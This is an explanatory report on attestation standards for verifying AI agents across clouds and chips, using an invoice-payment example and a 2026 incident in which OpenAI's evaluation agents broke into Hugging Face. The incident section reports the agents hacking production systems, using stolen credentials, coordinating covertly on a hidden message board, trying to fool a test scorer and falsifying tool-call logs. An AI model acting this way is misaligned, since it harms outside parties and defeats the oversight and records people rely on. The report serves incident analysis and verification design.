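# Open standards for verifying AI agents across clouds, models and frameworks

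## What it takes to verify an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses steps and carries them out through tools, such as reading a mailbox, querying a database or sending a payment. Verifying an agent means checking claims about it, such as which organisation runs it or which model it uses, against evidence beyond the claimant's word. Most of the methods are older than AI agents. Phones and cloud servers already use digital signatures and *remote attestation*, in which one computer sends another signed evidence of its hardware and the software it is running. Agents are harder to verify because several companies are usually involved in each one. The model may come from one supplier and the *agent framework* (the software around the model that manages its prompts, memory and tool calls) from another, while both run on a third company's cloud and a fourth company's chips.

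A furniture maker might let an agent pay its suppliers. The agent opens an invoice, matches it to a purchase order and sends a payment instruction to the furniture maker's bank. The bank, as the outsider, has to decide whether to release the money, and it has no contract with any of the four companies behind the agent.

Each of the four sees a different part of the payment. The model company sees the invoice only if it also runs the model for the customer. Every prompt and tool call passes through the framework company's code, but that code runs in the furniture maker's cloud account, so the framework company sees nothing unless the code reports back. The cloud company sees which machines started, when, and what they connected to, but not necessarily what they held in memory. The chip company can recognise the signing keys in its processors but does not see the invoice. The furniture maker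 sees more than any of them, but it is also the one with a reason to alter the record if a payment goes wrong.

Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running other companies' models, is an example of this split. According to AWS's *data protection* page, AWS copies each model company's software into accounts that the model company cannot enter, so the model company cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and the replies. For some models, AWS keeps traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and it promises in its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page not to share that traffic with third-party model companies. Customers can also influence whether Bedrock retains prompts and outputs at all, according to AWS's *Data retention* page. An investigator looking into a payment may therefore learn nothing from the model company and find that the cloud company kept no record either.

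### Six questions about one payment

"Can the bank trust this agent?" is too coarse a question to answer with evidence. It breaks into six:

1. Who is the agent, and which organisation answers for it?
2. What platform did it run on, meaning which hardware and which software loaded on it?
3. Which model answered?
4. What did the agent do?
5. Under whose authority, and under what policy, did it act?
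6. Was its behaviour acceptable?

The first three questions are easy to confuse. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a model (its trained weights), an agent (a configuration of prompt, tools and credentials), a workload (one running process on one host) and a delegation (what a person or organisation has permitted). A thousand copies of the invoice agent could run at once with the same weights and prompt, and only their workload identities would differ. Many organisations do not make these distinctions in practice. The paper cites a figure of 45.6% running agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use with each other. A bank that receives a shared key cannot use it to answer even the first question.

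A good answer to the first question also does not settle the second. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a credential proves an identity, while attestation proves the integrity of whatever underlies that identity. The fifth question is also separate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes attribution, which assigns responsibility for an outcome to the agents and people who caused it, from authorisation, which concerns whether someone entitled to approve the act had done so.

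Good answers to the first five questions don't guarantee a good answer to the sixth. Suppose a fraudster sends the furniture maker an invoice on a real supplier's letterhead with a new account number. The furniture maker's agent is registered, runs the approved model on unmodified hardware, stays under its spending limit and records the payment faithfully, but it still sends the money to the fraudster.

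### Hashes, signatures, nonces, measurements and logs

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from data. The same invoice always gives the same hash, changing one digit in the account number gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second invoice with the same hash as the first. Comparing hashes is therefore a quick way to detect changes, but a hash doesn't show who computed it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated monitor that, before the agent runs, compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) with the approved versions. The comparison runs inside a single process, and nobody signs the result. It would detect a tampered prompt inside the furniture maker's own systems, but the bank would still have to trust the furniture maker's report of the result.

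A *digital signature* ties data to a key. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. If the agent signs "pay €4,200 to the timber yard", the bank can tell that the holder of the agent's key signed exactly that text. The bank can't tell from the signature whether the yard delivered any timber or what software was holding the key.

A signature stays valid after it is used, so a thief who copied a signed message yesterday could send it again today and pass the check. To prevent this, the checking party first sends a *nonce*, a fresh random number, which the signed reply must include.

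A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from the rest and that can sign *measurements*, or hashes, of the software loaded into it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for signing a program's result. When a program *f* loads, the TEE records a measurement *m* that depends on the program's binary code. When *f* turns an input *x* into a result *r*, it computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and the TEE signs a document containing both *m* and *d*. In the furniture maker's case, *x* is the invoice and *r* is the payment instruction. If the source code of *f* is public, the bank can work out the expected *m*, check *d* against the invoice and payment instruction, and trace the signature to a key belonging to the chip or cloud company. The measurement *m* doesn't cover anything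 that enters the TEE after it is taken, such as a private prompt.

Often the bank will rely on the framework company's list of expected measurements instead of computing them itself. The company could give the bank one list and somebody else another. A *transparency log* is an append-only public record in which outsiders can detect later changes or deletions. Typically the operator periodically publishes a hash of all the entries so far, and if an entry is rewritten, the log no longer matches the hashes that outsiders have kept. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) generalises the idea to signed statements about any kind of supply chain. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued the architecture in June 2026. Such a log would make it hard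 for the framework company to deny having published a measurement, though the release behind the measurement might still be full of bugs.

### One attestation, from the chip to the bank

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the IETF's common vocabulary for attestation. This informational document names roles and messages but prescribes no protocol. The *attester* is the cloud machine running the invoice agent. It produces *evidence*, signed claims about its own state that nobody has yet checked. The chip company is the *endorser* and vouches that the signing key sits in genuine hardware. The framework company is a *reference value provider* and supplies the measurement that its approved release should produce. The model company could do the same for the model's weights. A *verifier* compares the evidence with these expected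 values and states a result. The bank, which acts on the result, is the *relying party*.

An attestation could then run as follows.

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next before launching it. The firmware measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system, and the operating system can go on to measure the agent software.
2. When a payment instruction arrives, the bank obtains a nonce from the verifier and passes it to the machine.
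3. The machine signs its measurements together with the nonce and returns them as evidence. The bank does not need to understand the evidence and forwards it to the verifier.
4. The verifier follows the signature up to a *trust anchor*, the key or organisation at which the chain ends and which the verifier has to take on trust. It checks the nonce, compares the measurements with the reference values and applies its own policy.
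5. The verifier signs an attestation result. The bank applies a policy of its own to that result, perhaps paying at once below €10,000 and telephoning the furniture maker above it.

This arrangement is the background-check model. In the alternative, the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents that result to any number of banks. Because every bank must be able to read the result but only the verifier reads the evidence, Birkholz and colleagues consider standard formats more relevant for results than for evidence in this model. Evidence tends to be specific to a vendor's hardware, but a verifier can translate it into vendor-neutral terms. It is convenient for the bank to trust one verifier and let it assess the makers of all the chips and clouds, but this gives the verifier a good deal of power.

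The nonce shows that the machine signed the evidence after the nonce was created, but the machine may have taken the measurements earlier, at start-up. If a machine measures its software at 6 a.m. and an attacker corrupts the agent's memory at noon, the machine can still return correct, freshly signed evidence at 3 p.m.

RFC 9334 does not define a message format. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines one, and it became an IETF Proposed Standard, RFC 9711, in April 2025. An EAT is a set of named claims in a protected, normally signed, envelope, and it can carry either evidence or results. The standard gives shared names to things that many devices report, including the manufacturer, the software version, whether debugging is enabled, the measurements, and a nonce with at least 64 bits of randomness. For a machine made of several parts, one token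 can enclose another. The cloud machine's token could enclose a token that the AI accelerator chip signed with its own key. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute a good token from somebody else's accelerator.

None of these shared claims is defined for an AI model, a prompt or a tool call. A measurement claim could hold the hash of a model's weights, but sender and receiver would have to agree on that in a *profile*, a document that fixes which claims and algorithms a particular use requires. Lundblade and colleagues hold that nobody can standardise what machines measure across platforms. They leave the rules for how a verifier should judge a claim to local policy.

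### What each kind of evidence can show

Attestation is one of four kinds of evidence that the bank might ask for.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log | What the agent's own software recorded, in what order, and whether anyone altered it later | Whether the software recorded everything, and truthfully |
| Attestation | Which measured hardware and software the machine had loaded | What that software then did, and who authorised it |
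| Proof of computation | That a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input | Whether the input was genuine and the output sensible |
| Behavioural test | How often the agent acted acceptably in the cases tried | Cases nobody tried, and whether the tested agent is the one now running |

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares a signed log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and attestation to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer. The log records what happened and what was authorised, while attestation gives some independent assurance about the platform that produced the log. Sokolov proposes binding the two and tested the idea on an emulated Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that accumulates measurements as a machine starts. A fresh report of a good state passed. When he changed the measurement that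 stood for the model, the signature remained valid but the comparison failed. Checks also failed for an old report replayed under a new nonce and for a forged action attached to a genuine report. The test ran entirely in software and used a stand-in value for the model's hash, so it shows that the protocol works but does not test the strength of any hardware. The model change was detectable only because the design measures the model, which Sokolov notes not every deployment does.

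Proofs of computation, some of which use cryptography to show that a model ran correctly, address the third question. Neither these proofs nor attestation addresses the sixth. Jin and colleagues built their system to prove that a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs, ran before the agent replied. In their tests, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content. A dishonest developer can also read the guardrail's open code to look for ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

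Some researchers want attestation to cover conduct as well. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system for agents on high-performance computers that attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. For the invoice agent, a constraint might be that every payment matches a purchase order. This comes closer to answering the sixth question than measuring code can, but it is limited by how well the constraints are chosen. Paying the fraudulent invoice, which has the right order number but the wrong account, would satisfy the purchase-order constraint.

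Behavioural tests do address the sixth question. A tester can feed the agent duplicate invoices, altered account numbers and documents with hidden instructions, and count the bad payments. The count is an estimate, because the same model can respond differently to the same input, and it applies only to the version tested. Attestation can help the bank establish that the furniture maker is running that version, so tests and attestation are much more useful together.

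### What "open" and "interoperable" mean

A standard for verifying AI agents can be open in four ways, and it may be open in some but not others. Its *format is published* if anyone can read the specification. It offers a *free right to implement* if anyone may build a product on it without a fee, a patent licence or permission. Its *governance is neutral* if no single company can decide what the next version contains. It offers a *free choice of verifier* if the relying party can pick who judges the evidence, or judge it itself.

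The last is the easiest to lose without noticing. A chip company could publish its evidence format, let anyone use it for free and hand it to a neutral body, yet give the reference values only to its own verification service. The bank could then read every field but would still have to send the evidence to that service to have it verified. Open-source verifiers such as Veraison, which Sokolov discusses, do not help a bank that cannot get the reference values. EAT allows something similar, because a token may name a profile that the public cannot read.

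Interoperability is often defined broadly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the term for both connections between technical systems and consistency between countries' rules. Verification needs a narrower test, which is whether two independent verifiers reach the same result from the same evidence. A shared format does not guarantee this. If the invoice machine's firmware is one version out of date, one verifier may pass it with a warning while another rejects it. Both have handled the EAT correctly, because the standard leaves the judgement to them. To agree reliably, they would need the same reference values, the same policy and the same words for their verdicts. A common set of verdicts (none, affirming, warning, contraindicated) existed in July 2026, but Sokolov could cite it only as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone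 may submit to the IETF and that has no formal status as a standard.

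## The Hugging Face intrusion and who held the evidence

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Unlike the bank in the invoice example, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. They belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the two companies worked this out by comparing records a week after the attack ended.

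OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well an AI model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody could download. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data.

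On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and they warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. A server name alone is weak evidence, since attackers often route their traffic through somebody else's machine, but together the matches made a link to OpenAI hard to dismiss.

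OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models as the cause on 21 July and wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. According to the technical report, however, the alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and concerned separate activity that had played no part in the attack.

### Which records each company held

Hugging Face had the logs of its own platform, including the machines that process uploaded datasets. The agents had worked from a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, combines the two sets of logs. According to the summary reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered about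 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face could not have counted on getting the sandbox logs, and if the agents had used a machine it couldn't reach, it would have seen only their activity on its own platform.

Only OpenAI could look up which models had run, what instructions they had received and which safeguards it had switched off for the test. It also held the messages the agents had sent one another and their transcripts, which record their tool calls and written reasoning.

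Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI's first announcement gave much the same explanation. Outside investigators who later read the agents' reasoning concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face's summary also refers to "the agent" in the singular, while the investigators counted about 700 attackers.

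Some other companies' customers were less able than Hugging Face to find out what had happened. On 28 July OpenAI reported that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. Its technical report also describes an episode in May, when agents used exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting that episode with the July attack. Someone who logs in with a valid credential looks much like the account's owner, so the owners would have had trouble discovering any of this without OpenAI's help, let alone tracing it to a particular model.

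### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse how the agents had behaved. Their 91-page analysis and OpenAI's own 37-page report both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

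All these figures are based on OpenAI's logs. The message board was a directory in Artifactory, the internal store from which OpenAI's agents fetched software packages, and the agents wrote their messages as folder names. OpenAI copied the directory on 20 July and gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from it, most of them fragments of files. Wijk and colleagues pieced together about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages from these entries, and they believe the entries they couldn't classify contain a few thousand more messages. They compared the board with about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching its own data.

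The investigators tested the transcripts they received by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This is a good check for missing transcripts if the messages survive, but it would not reveal an agent missing from both the messages and the transcripts. For agents' conversations elsewhere in Artifactory, the investigators had OpenAI's estimate that the directory held at least 95% of the total. The estimate was consistent with what they had seen, but they did not investigate it carefully.

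They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they significantly revised their report both times. They could ask for datasets and interview researchers, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and couldn't query the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could no longer use the model either.

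OpenAI also set the scope. It limited the period to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text except the general terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues state that they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. One marked gap concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal model, which is much of what anyone would need to know to explain the model's behaviour. METR has separately called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and it acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent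 root cause investigations*.

### The case against relying on one vendor

A company that investigates its own product has a conflict of interest, because it has reasons to prefer the kinder reading and to stop looking early. OpenAI's report contains much that embarrasses the company, which counts in the report's favour. But Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit, so readers have only OpenAI's word for how it handled the earlier warnings. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and legislation if companies would not agree.

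Even an honest vendor sees only part of an incident. OpenAI held far more records than Hugging Face did, yet on 17 July it was asking about the intrusion as a possible victim. The alert two days later looked like an internal problem until Hugging Face supplied the matching evidence.

A system that keeps its own log can also corrupt it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. The agents had learned to replace part of the software that carries out tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The falsifications found were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out more careful falsifications,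 which would have been harder to find.

The same problem affected the analysis. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, read most of them. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have caught it. A model from another developer would also have had faults, but probably not all the same ones.

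Hugging Face first tried to read the logs with commercial models hosted by their providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used another developer's model, GLM-5.2, which it could download and run on its own machines. A company locked in to one vendor's service for reading its logs would have been stuck at that point. Lock-in can also build up slowly. If only the framework company's software can check the furniture maker's old payment records, the furniture maker can't change supplier without losing the ability to check them, and the framework company can charge more as a result.

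Finally, evidence disappears when a vendor changes its systems. OpenAI took the first Artifactory server offline on 5 July and switched to a fresh one the next day. It told the investigators that this erased the messages on the first server's board. OpenAI says in its technical report that it preserved the old server's storage, so a copy may exist, but outsiders depend on OpenAI to produce it. After discovering the attack, OpenAI rebuilt the compromised machines, as Hugging Face did with its own, and stopped running the internal model. These were sensible precautions, but they left the outside investigators unable to rerun the model that did most of the damage. The same loss would occur if a vendor retired an old model to save money.

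### What vendors can say in reply

Vendors can fairly answer that they see more than anyone else. Nobody could have recovered the agents' reasoning or reliably counted the agents from Hugging Face's logs alone, and the outside investigators could do little without OpenAI's data and explanations from its staff.

Although OpenAI could see a great deal, it was slow to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's report, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that somebody had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on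 7 July, the day before the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The vendor's better view of events is a strong reason to obtain its records, but it doesn't justify letting the vendor be the only judge of them.

Outside access also creates risks. The transcripts of this attack contain working techniques for breaking into systems, along with other people's credentials, and an ordinary customer's transcripts might contain invoices or medical letters. Hugging Face said one benefit of running its own analysis was that no credentials left its systems. Having investigators work on the vendor's premises, as OpenAI did, reduces the risk of a leak, but it lets the vendor decide what the investigators see and for how long.

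The work was also expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI gave them free, and they took up the time of nine OpenAI researchers during a crisis. That seems a small sum for an intrusion in which agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, but it would be absurd for a disputed payment of €4,200. Routine checks therefore have to rely on evidence that machines produce automatically, which is a large part of the appeal of attestation.

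### Would attested evidence have settled the matter?

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company that developed the TRACE format for AI runtime evidence, argued on 25 August that the intrusion showed the need for it. OPAQUE said in the statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did. That is true, though OPAQUE has a commercial interest in TRACE.

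Suppose OpenAI had run its evaluation on machines that measured the model, the sandbox software and its settings, signed every recorded tool call, and regularly sent a hash of the records to a public log.

| Fact in question | Would attested evidence have settled it? |
|---|---|
| Which models ran | Yes, if the design measured the models' weights |
| Which safeguards OpenAI had switched off | Yes, for safeguards included in the measured settings |
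| Whether the investigators received unaltered transcripts | Largely, for everything logged before the attack ended |
| Which commands the agents really ran | Only if the recorder was out of the agents' reach |
| Whose agents were inside Hugging Face | Not from what Hugging Face received |
| Why the agents attacked | No |
| Whether OpenAI should have stopped the evaluation in June | No |

The transcripts are the best argument for OPAQUE. Most were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset, and OpenAI assured the investigators that nobody had redacted them. If hashes of the records had already been stored outside the company, the investigators could have confirmed for themselves that each surviving record was the original. Numbered entries would have shown where something was missing, though the investigators would still have had to ask OpenAI why.

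Attested evidence about safeguards would have added less than OPAQUE implies. OpenAI said in its first announcement that it had reduced them for the test, so a signed record would have confirmed what the company had already admitted. The measurement of the sandbox would probably have shown no problem, because the agents got out through a flaw that the makers of the approved software didn't yet know about.

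The falsified tool calls are harder to reconcile with OPAQUE's claim that such evidence can prove what agents did. The agents altered the tool-running software after it had started, so a measurement taken at start-up would not have detected this. If the signing component took its information from that software, it would have put a valid signature on a false record. A separate recorder would have done better if the agents couldn't reach it, but they were unusually good at getting past barriers.

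Attestation would have helped Hugging Face least during the week when it most needed to know whose agents had broken in. The agents came in through another company's sandbox with credentials taken from Hugging Face's users, and they had no reason to attach a token identifying themselves as OpenAI's. Hugging Face could have required a token from every visitor, but that would also have turned away ordinary users whose computers couldn't supply one.

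## MITRE's framework for attestation across clouds and chips

Even the visitors that could have supplied a token would have sent Hugging Face several incompatible kinds, because each chip maker has designed its own attestation evidence. A program that checks one maker's evidence can't necessarily read another's. The furniture maker's bank would have the same problem if one customer ran its agent on AMD processors and another on Intel's. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, is drafting a framework meant to work across all these kinds of evidence.

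### Four technologies and their evidence

AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA each protect a whole *virtual machine* (VM), a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. They isolate the VM's memory so that the cloud company's software can't read it. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode offers similar protection on its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run many large AI models. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) traces where each technology's signatures come from, and these sources have little in common.

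| Technology | Usual form of evidence | Where the signature leads | What the evidence describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Binary report | A key in the individual chip, then AMD's root key | The VM as launched, firmware versions, whether debugging is off |
| Intel TDX | Binary "quote" | Intel's quoting enclave, then Intel's root certificate authority | The VM as launched, firmware versions, whether debugging is off |
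| Arm CCA | Token in two parts | The root key of the particular Arm platform | The platform and, separately, the VM, which Arm calls a realm |
| NVIDIA GPU | Device report, often exchanged for an EAT | A key in the GPU, then NVIDIA's certificates or its attestation service | GPU model, firmware and driver versions, whether confidential mode is on |

A verifier needs separate code, certificates and reference values for each row. AMD's signature doesn't cover an NVIDIA GPU, so an agent whose model runs on GPUs needs evidence from two chip makers.

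A cloud company can do much of this work for the bank. MITRE's *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026) describes cloud services that take the raw report from a VM, check it against the chip maker's certificates and security advisories, and return a signed token. Some also tie the token to the software image the customer launched. The token is simple for the bank to read, but the cloud company signs it, so the bank has to trust that the company checked the chip's report honestly. If somebody broke into the service, or a government pressured the company, the bank could receive a valid token for a machine that should have failed the check.

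### A draft for continuous attestation

According to Spina and colleagues, most attestation happens once, usually when the machine starts, so it misses later tampering. In their framework, the machine keeps checking itself for as long as it runs.

MITRE wrote the draft with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. Fr0ntierX develops a confidential-computing platform, and Invary makes software that detects tampering with the kernel, the core of a running operating system. The framework includes kernel checks, so Invary stands to gain from the framework's adoption, although the draft does not endorse any product.

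The project's web page, MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, offers version 0.9.6, a public review draft from May 2026. MITRE accepted comments until 31 August 2026 and promised to consider them all for the next revision. It has not yet produced its planned open-source reference implementation, and MITRE's *Threat Model* (2026) leaves testing the defences on such an implementation to future work. For now, the case for the framework rests on argument rather than experiment. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that sets standards for security chips, has a rival draft at an equally early stage. That draft, *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), has a warning on its cover not to design products from it.

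### Six roles and a split verifier

For the invoice agent, MITRE's six roles would work out as follows.

- The *target machine* is the VM in which the agent runs.
- The *measurement data gatherer*, inside the VM, collects evidence about it.
- The *reference data gatherer* fetches the expected values from the companies that supplied the software.
- The *appraiser* compares the evidence with the expected values and reaches a verdict.
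- The *publisher* signs the verdict and sends it out.
- The *enterprise validator*, the relying party, acts on the verdict, for example by cutting off the agent's access to encryption keys.

MITRE's framework splits the verifier that Birkholz and colleagues describe into two roles, the gatherer of reference values and the appraiser, and moves the appraiser into the TEE or beside it in the same hardware-isolated area. Spina and colleagues explain that a thorough check of the kernel can involve gigabytes of memory, which is too much to send out every minute, and that the memory may contain things the furniture maker doesn't want to show anyone. With the appraiser on the same machine, only the signed verdict has to leave it.

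But the bank can't judge most of the evidence itself. It is in much the same position as an end user, who under the draft sees only the chip's report and an overall status. The hashes of the installed software and the results of the kernel checks go to the company operating the application. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a misconfigured or tampered-with appraiser could sign a false pass with full authority, and recommend including a hash of its policy in the evidence. This would reveal a changed policy to anyone who already knew the hash of a good one. But the bank still couldn't freely choose its verifier, because the verifier comes with the machine.

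A dishonest publisher could withhold an unfavorable verdict or resend an old favorable one. To prevent this, every message carries a counter that must increase, and a validator that receives no message for a set time stops trusting the machine. The verdicts also go into a public transparency log, so a publisher that sent the bank one verdict and logged a different one would leave proof of it. These measures can't reveal a wrong verdict from the appraiser, because the messages and the log would still match.

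### Three layers and one verdict

The appraiser judges the platform, the software image and the running system separately. The draft divides the runtime layer into two parts.

| Layer | What it checks | Examples of evidence | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Whether the TEE is genuine and its firmware acceptable | The chip's signed report, firmware versions | Pass or fail |
| Image | Whether the loaded software is the approved software | Hashes of programs, suppliers' signatures | Pass or fail |
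| Runtime (kernel) | Whether anything has altered the kernel since start-up | Hashes of kernel tables, list of loaded modules | Pass, alert or fail |
| Runtime (application) | Whether programs keep to their expected behaviour | New processes, network connections | Pass, alert or fail |

If any layer fails, the overall verdict is a fail. If no layer fails but at least one raises an alert, the verdict is an alert, and the machine stays trusted while the publisher warns the validator. A layer that the operator hasn't switched on counts as "not applicable" and doesn't affect the verdict. A pass from a machine that checks only its platform therefore shows much less than a pass across all the layers. The publisher has to disclose which layers are active, and the bank would need to check that disclosure.

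After a fail, the machine loses its keys. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing it with a newly attested one instead of repairing it.

To guard against insiders, the image layer uses expected values set by the suppliers of the operating system and monitoring tools for those parts, and the customer can't override them. But the customer sets the values for its own applications, so a dishonest administrator at the furniture maker could still approve a doctored invoice agent, though not a doctored kernel. This gap matters because the furniture maker is the party with a reason to alter the payment records.

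The machine collects runtime evidence every 60 seconds by default. Operators can change the interval but must disclose it, and the draft recommends that the machine go no longer than twice the interval without sending evidence. An agent can send a payment in far less than a minute, so an attacker who took over the machine just after one check could move the money before the next. The draft also recommends that machines accept requests for an immediate check. The bank could request one before releasing a large payment, though this would help only if the check detected the attack.

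### Who stands between the chip and the bank

Spina and colleagues sort the paths by which evidence reaches a relying party into three types of trust anchor.

| Type | How the evidence arrives | Whom the bank has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A, silicon-rooted | Certificates lead straight from the chip to its maker's public root | The chip maker, as a manufacturer |
| B, provider-mediated | A cloud company's credential or checking service is in the path | The chip maker and the cloud company |
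| C, vendor-service-mediated | An online service run by the chip maker issues the token | The chip maker, as a manufacturer and as a service operator |

Evidence that passes through a vendor's online service can fail in ways that silicon-rooted evidence does not, even if the same company makes the chip and runs the service. The service has its own staff and servers, and it can stop responding or issue a wrong token even when the chip is sound.

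A relying party declares which types of evidence it accepts, which the draft calls its Provider Trust Stance. A *Provider-Inclusive* party accepts all types, a *Provider-Limited* party accepts only some, and a *Provider-Independent* party accepts only silicon-rooted evidence. Each relying party, not the machine's operator, chooses its stance, so one machine may have to satisfy several parties with different stances.

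The types can be ranked by how many parties could deceive the customer, although MITRE calls them "descriptive, not hierarchical". Provider-mediated evidence requires trust in everyone that silicon-rooted evidence does, plus the cloud company. MITRE counts a compromised or coerced verification service among the framework's adversaries and notes that only the Provider-Independent stance excludes it. MITRE's description still has some merit, because a small bank that struggles to keep up with AMD's firmware advisories might make more mistakes checking the evidence itself than a cloud company's service would.

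MITRE's *Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026) lists three areas of compliance in which a relying party may need evidence independent of the cloud provider: some requirements of FedRAMP High, a demanding level of the US government's approval scheme for cloud services; sovereign-cloud requirements; and certain decisions under CMMC, the US defence department's security certification for contractors. Attestation covers only part of such schemes. MITRE says the framework can supply evidence for about 21 of the 110 controls in CMMC Level 2, although its table lists only 13.

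Independence also matters when the relying party didn't choose the cloud company, or when the two are in different jurisdictions. The bank had no say in the furniture maker's choice of cloud, so it would naturally take the Provider-Independent stance. That stance would also be an obvious choice in any dispute about what the cloud company had done.

### An AMD processor and eight NVIDIA GPUs

Suppose the invoice agent runs its own copy of a large model on a machine with one AMD processor and eight NVIDIA GPUs. The bank opens an encrypted connection to the machine, whose TEE holds the connection's private key. The matching public key is *K*.

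1. The appraiser issues a fresh random challenge, *c*.
2. The machine computes a nonce for the processor, for example *n* = Hash(Hash(*K*), *c*). AMD's hardware signs a report containing *n*.
3. The machine computes a nonce for the GPUs from the same inputs, for example *g* = Hash("GPU", Hash(*K*), *c*). Each of the eight GPUs signs its own report containing *g*.
4. The appraiser, which knows *K* and *c*, computes *n* and *g* for itself and compares them with the values in the nine reports.
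5. It checks AMD's and NVIDIA's signatures, compares the firmware and driver versions with the required minimums, and confirms that every GPU is in confidential mode.

Spina and colleagues require only that the appraiser can recompute the GPU nonce from the inputs used for the processor's nonce alone. They don't prescribe these formulas, so a bank with its own verifier would have to know which one the machine used.

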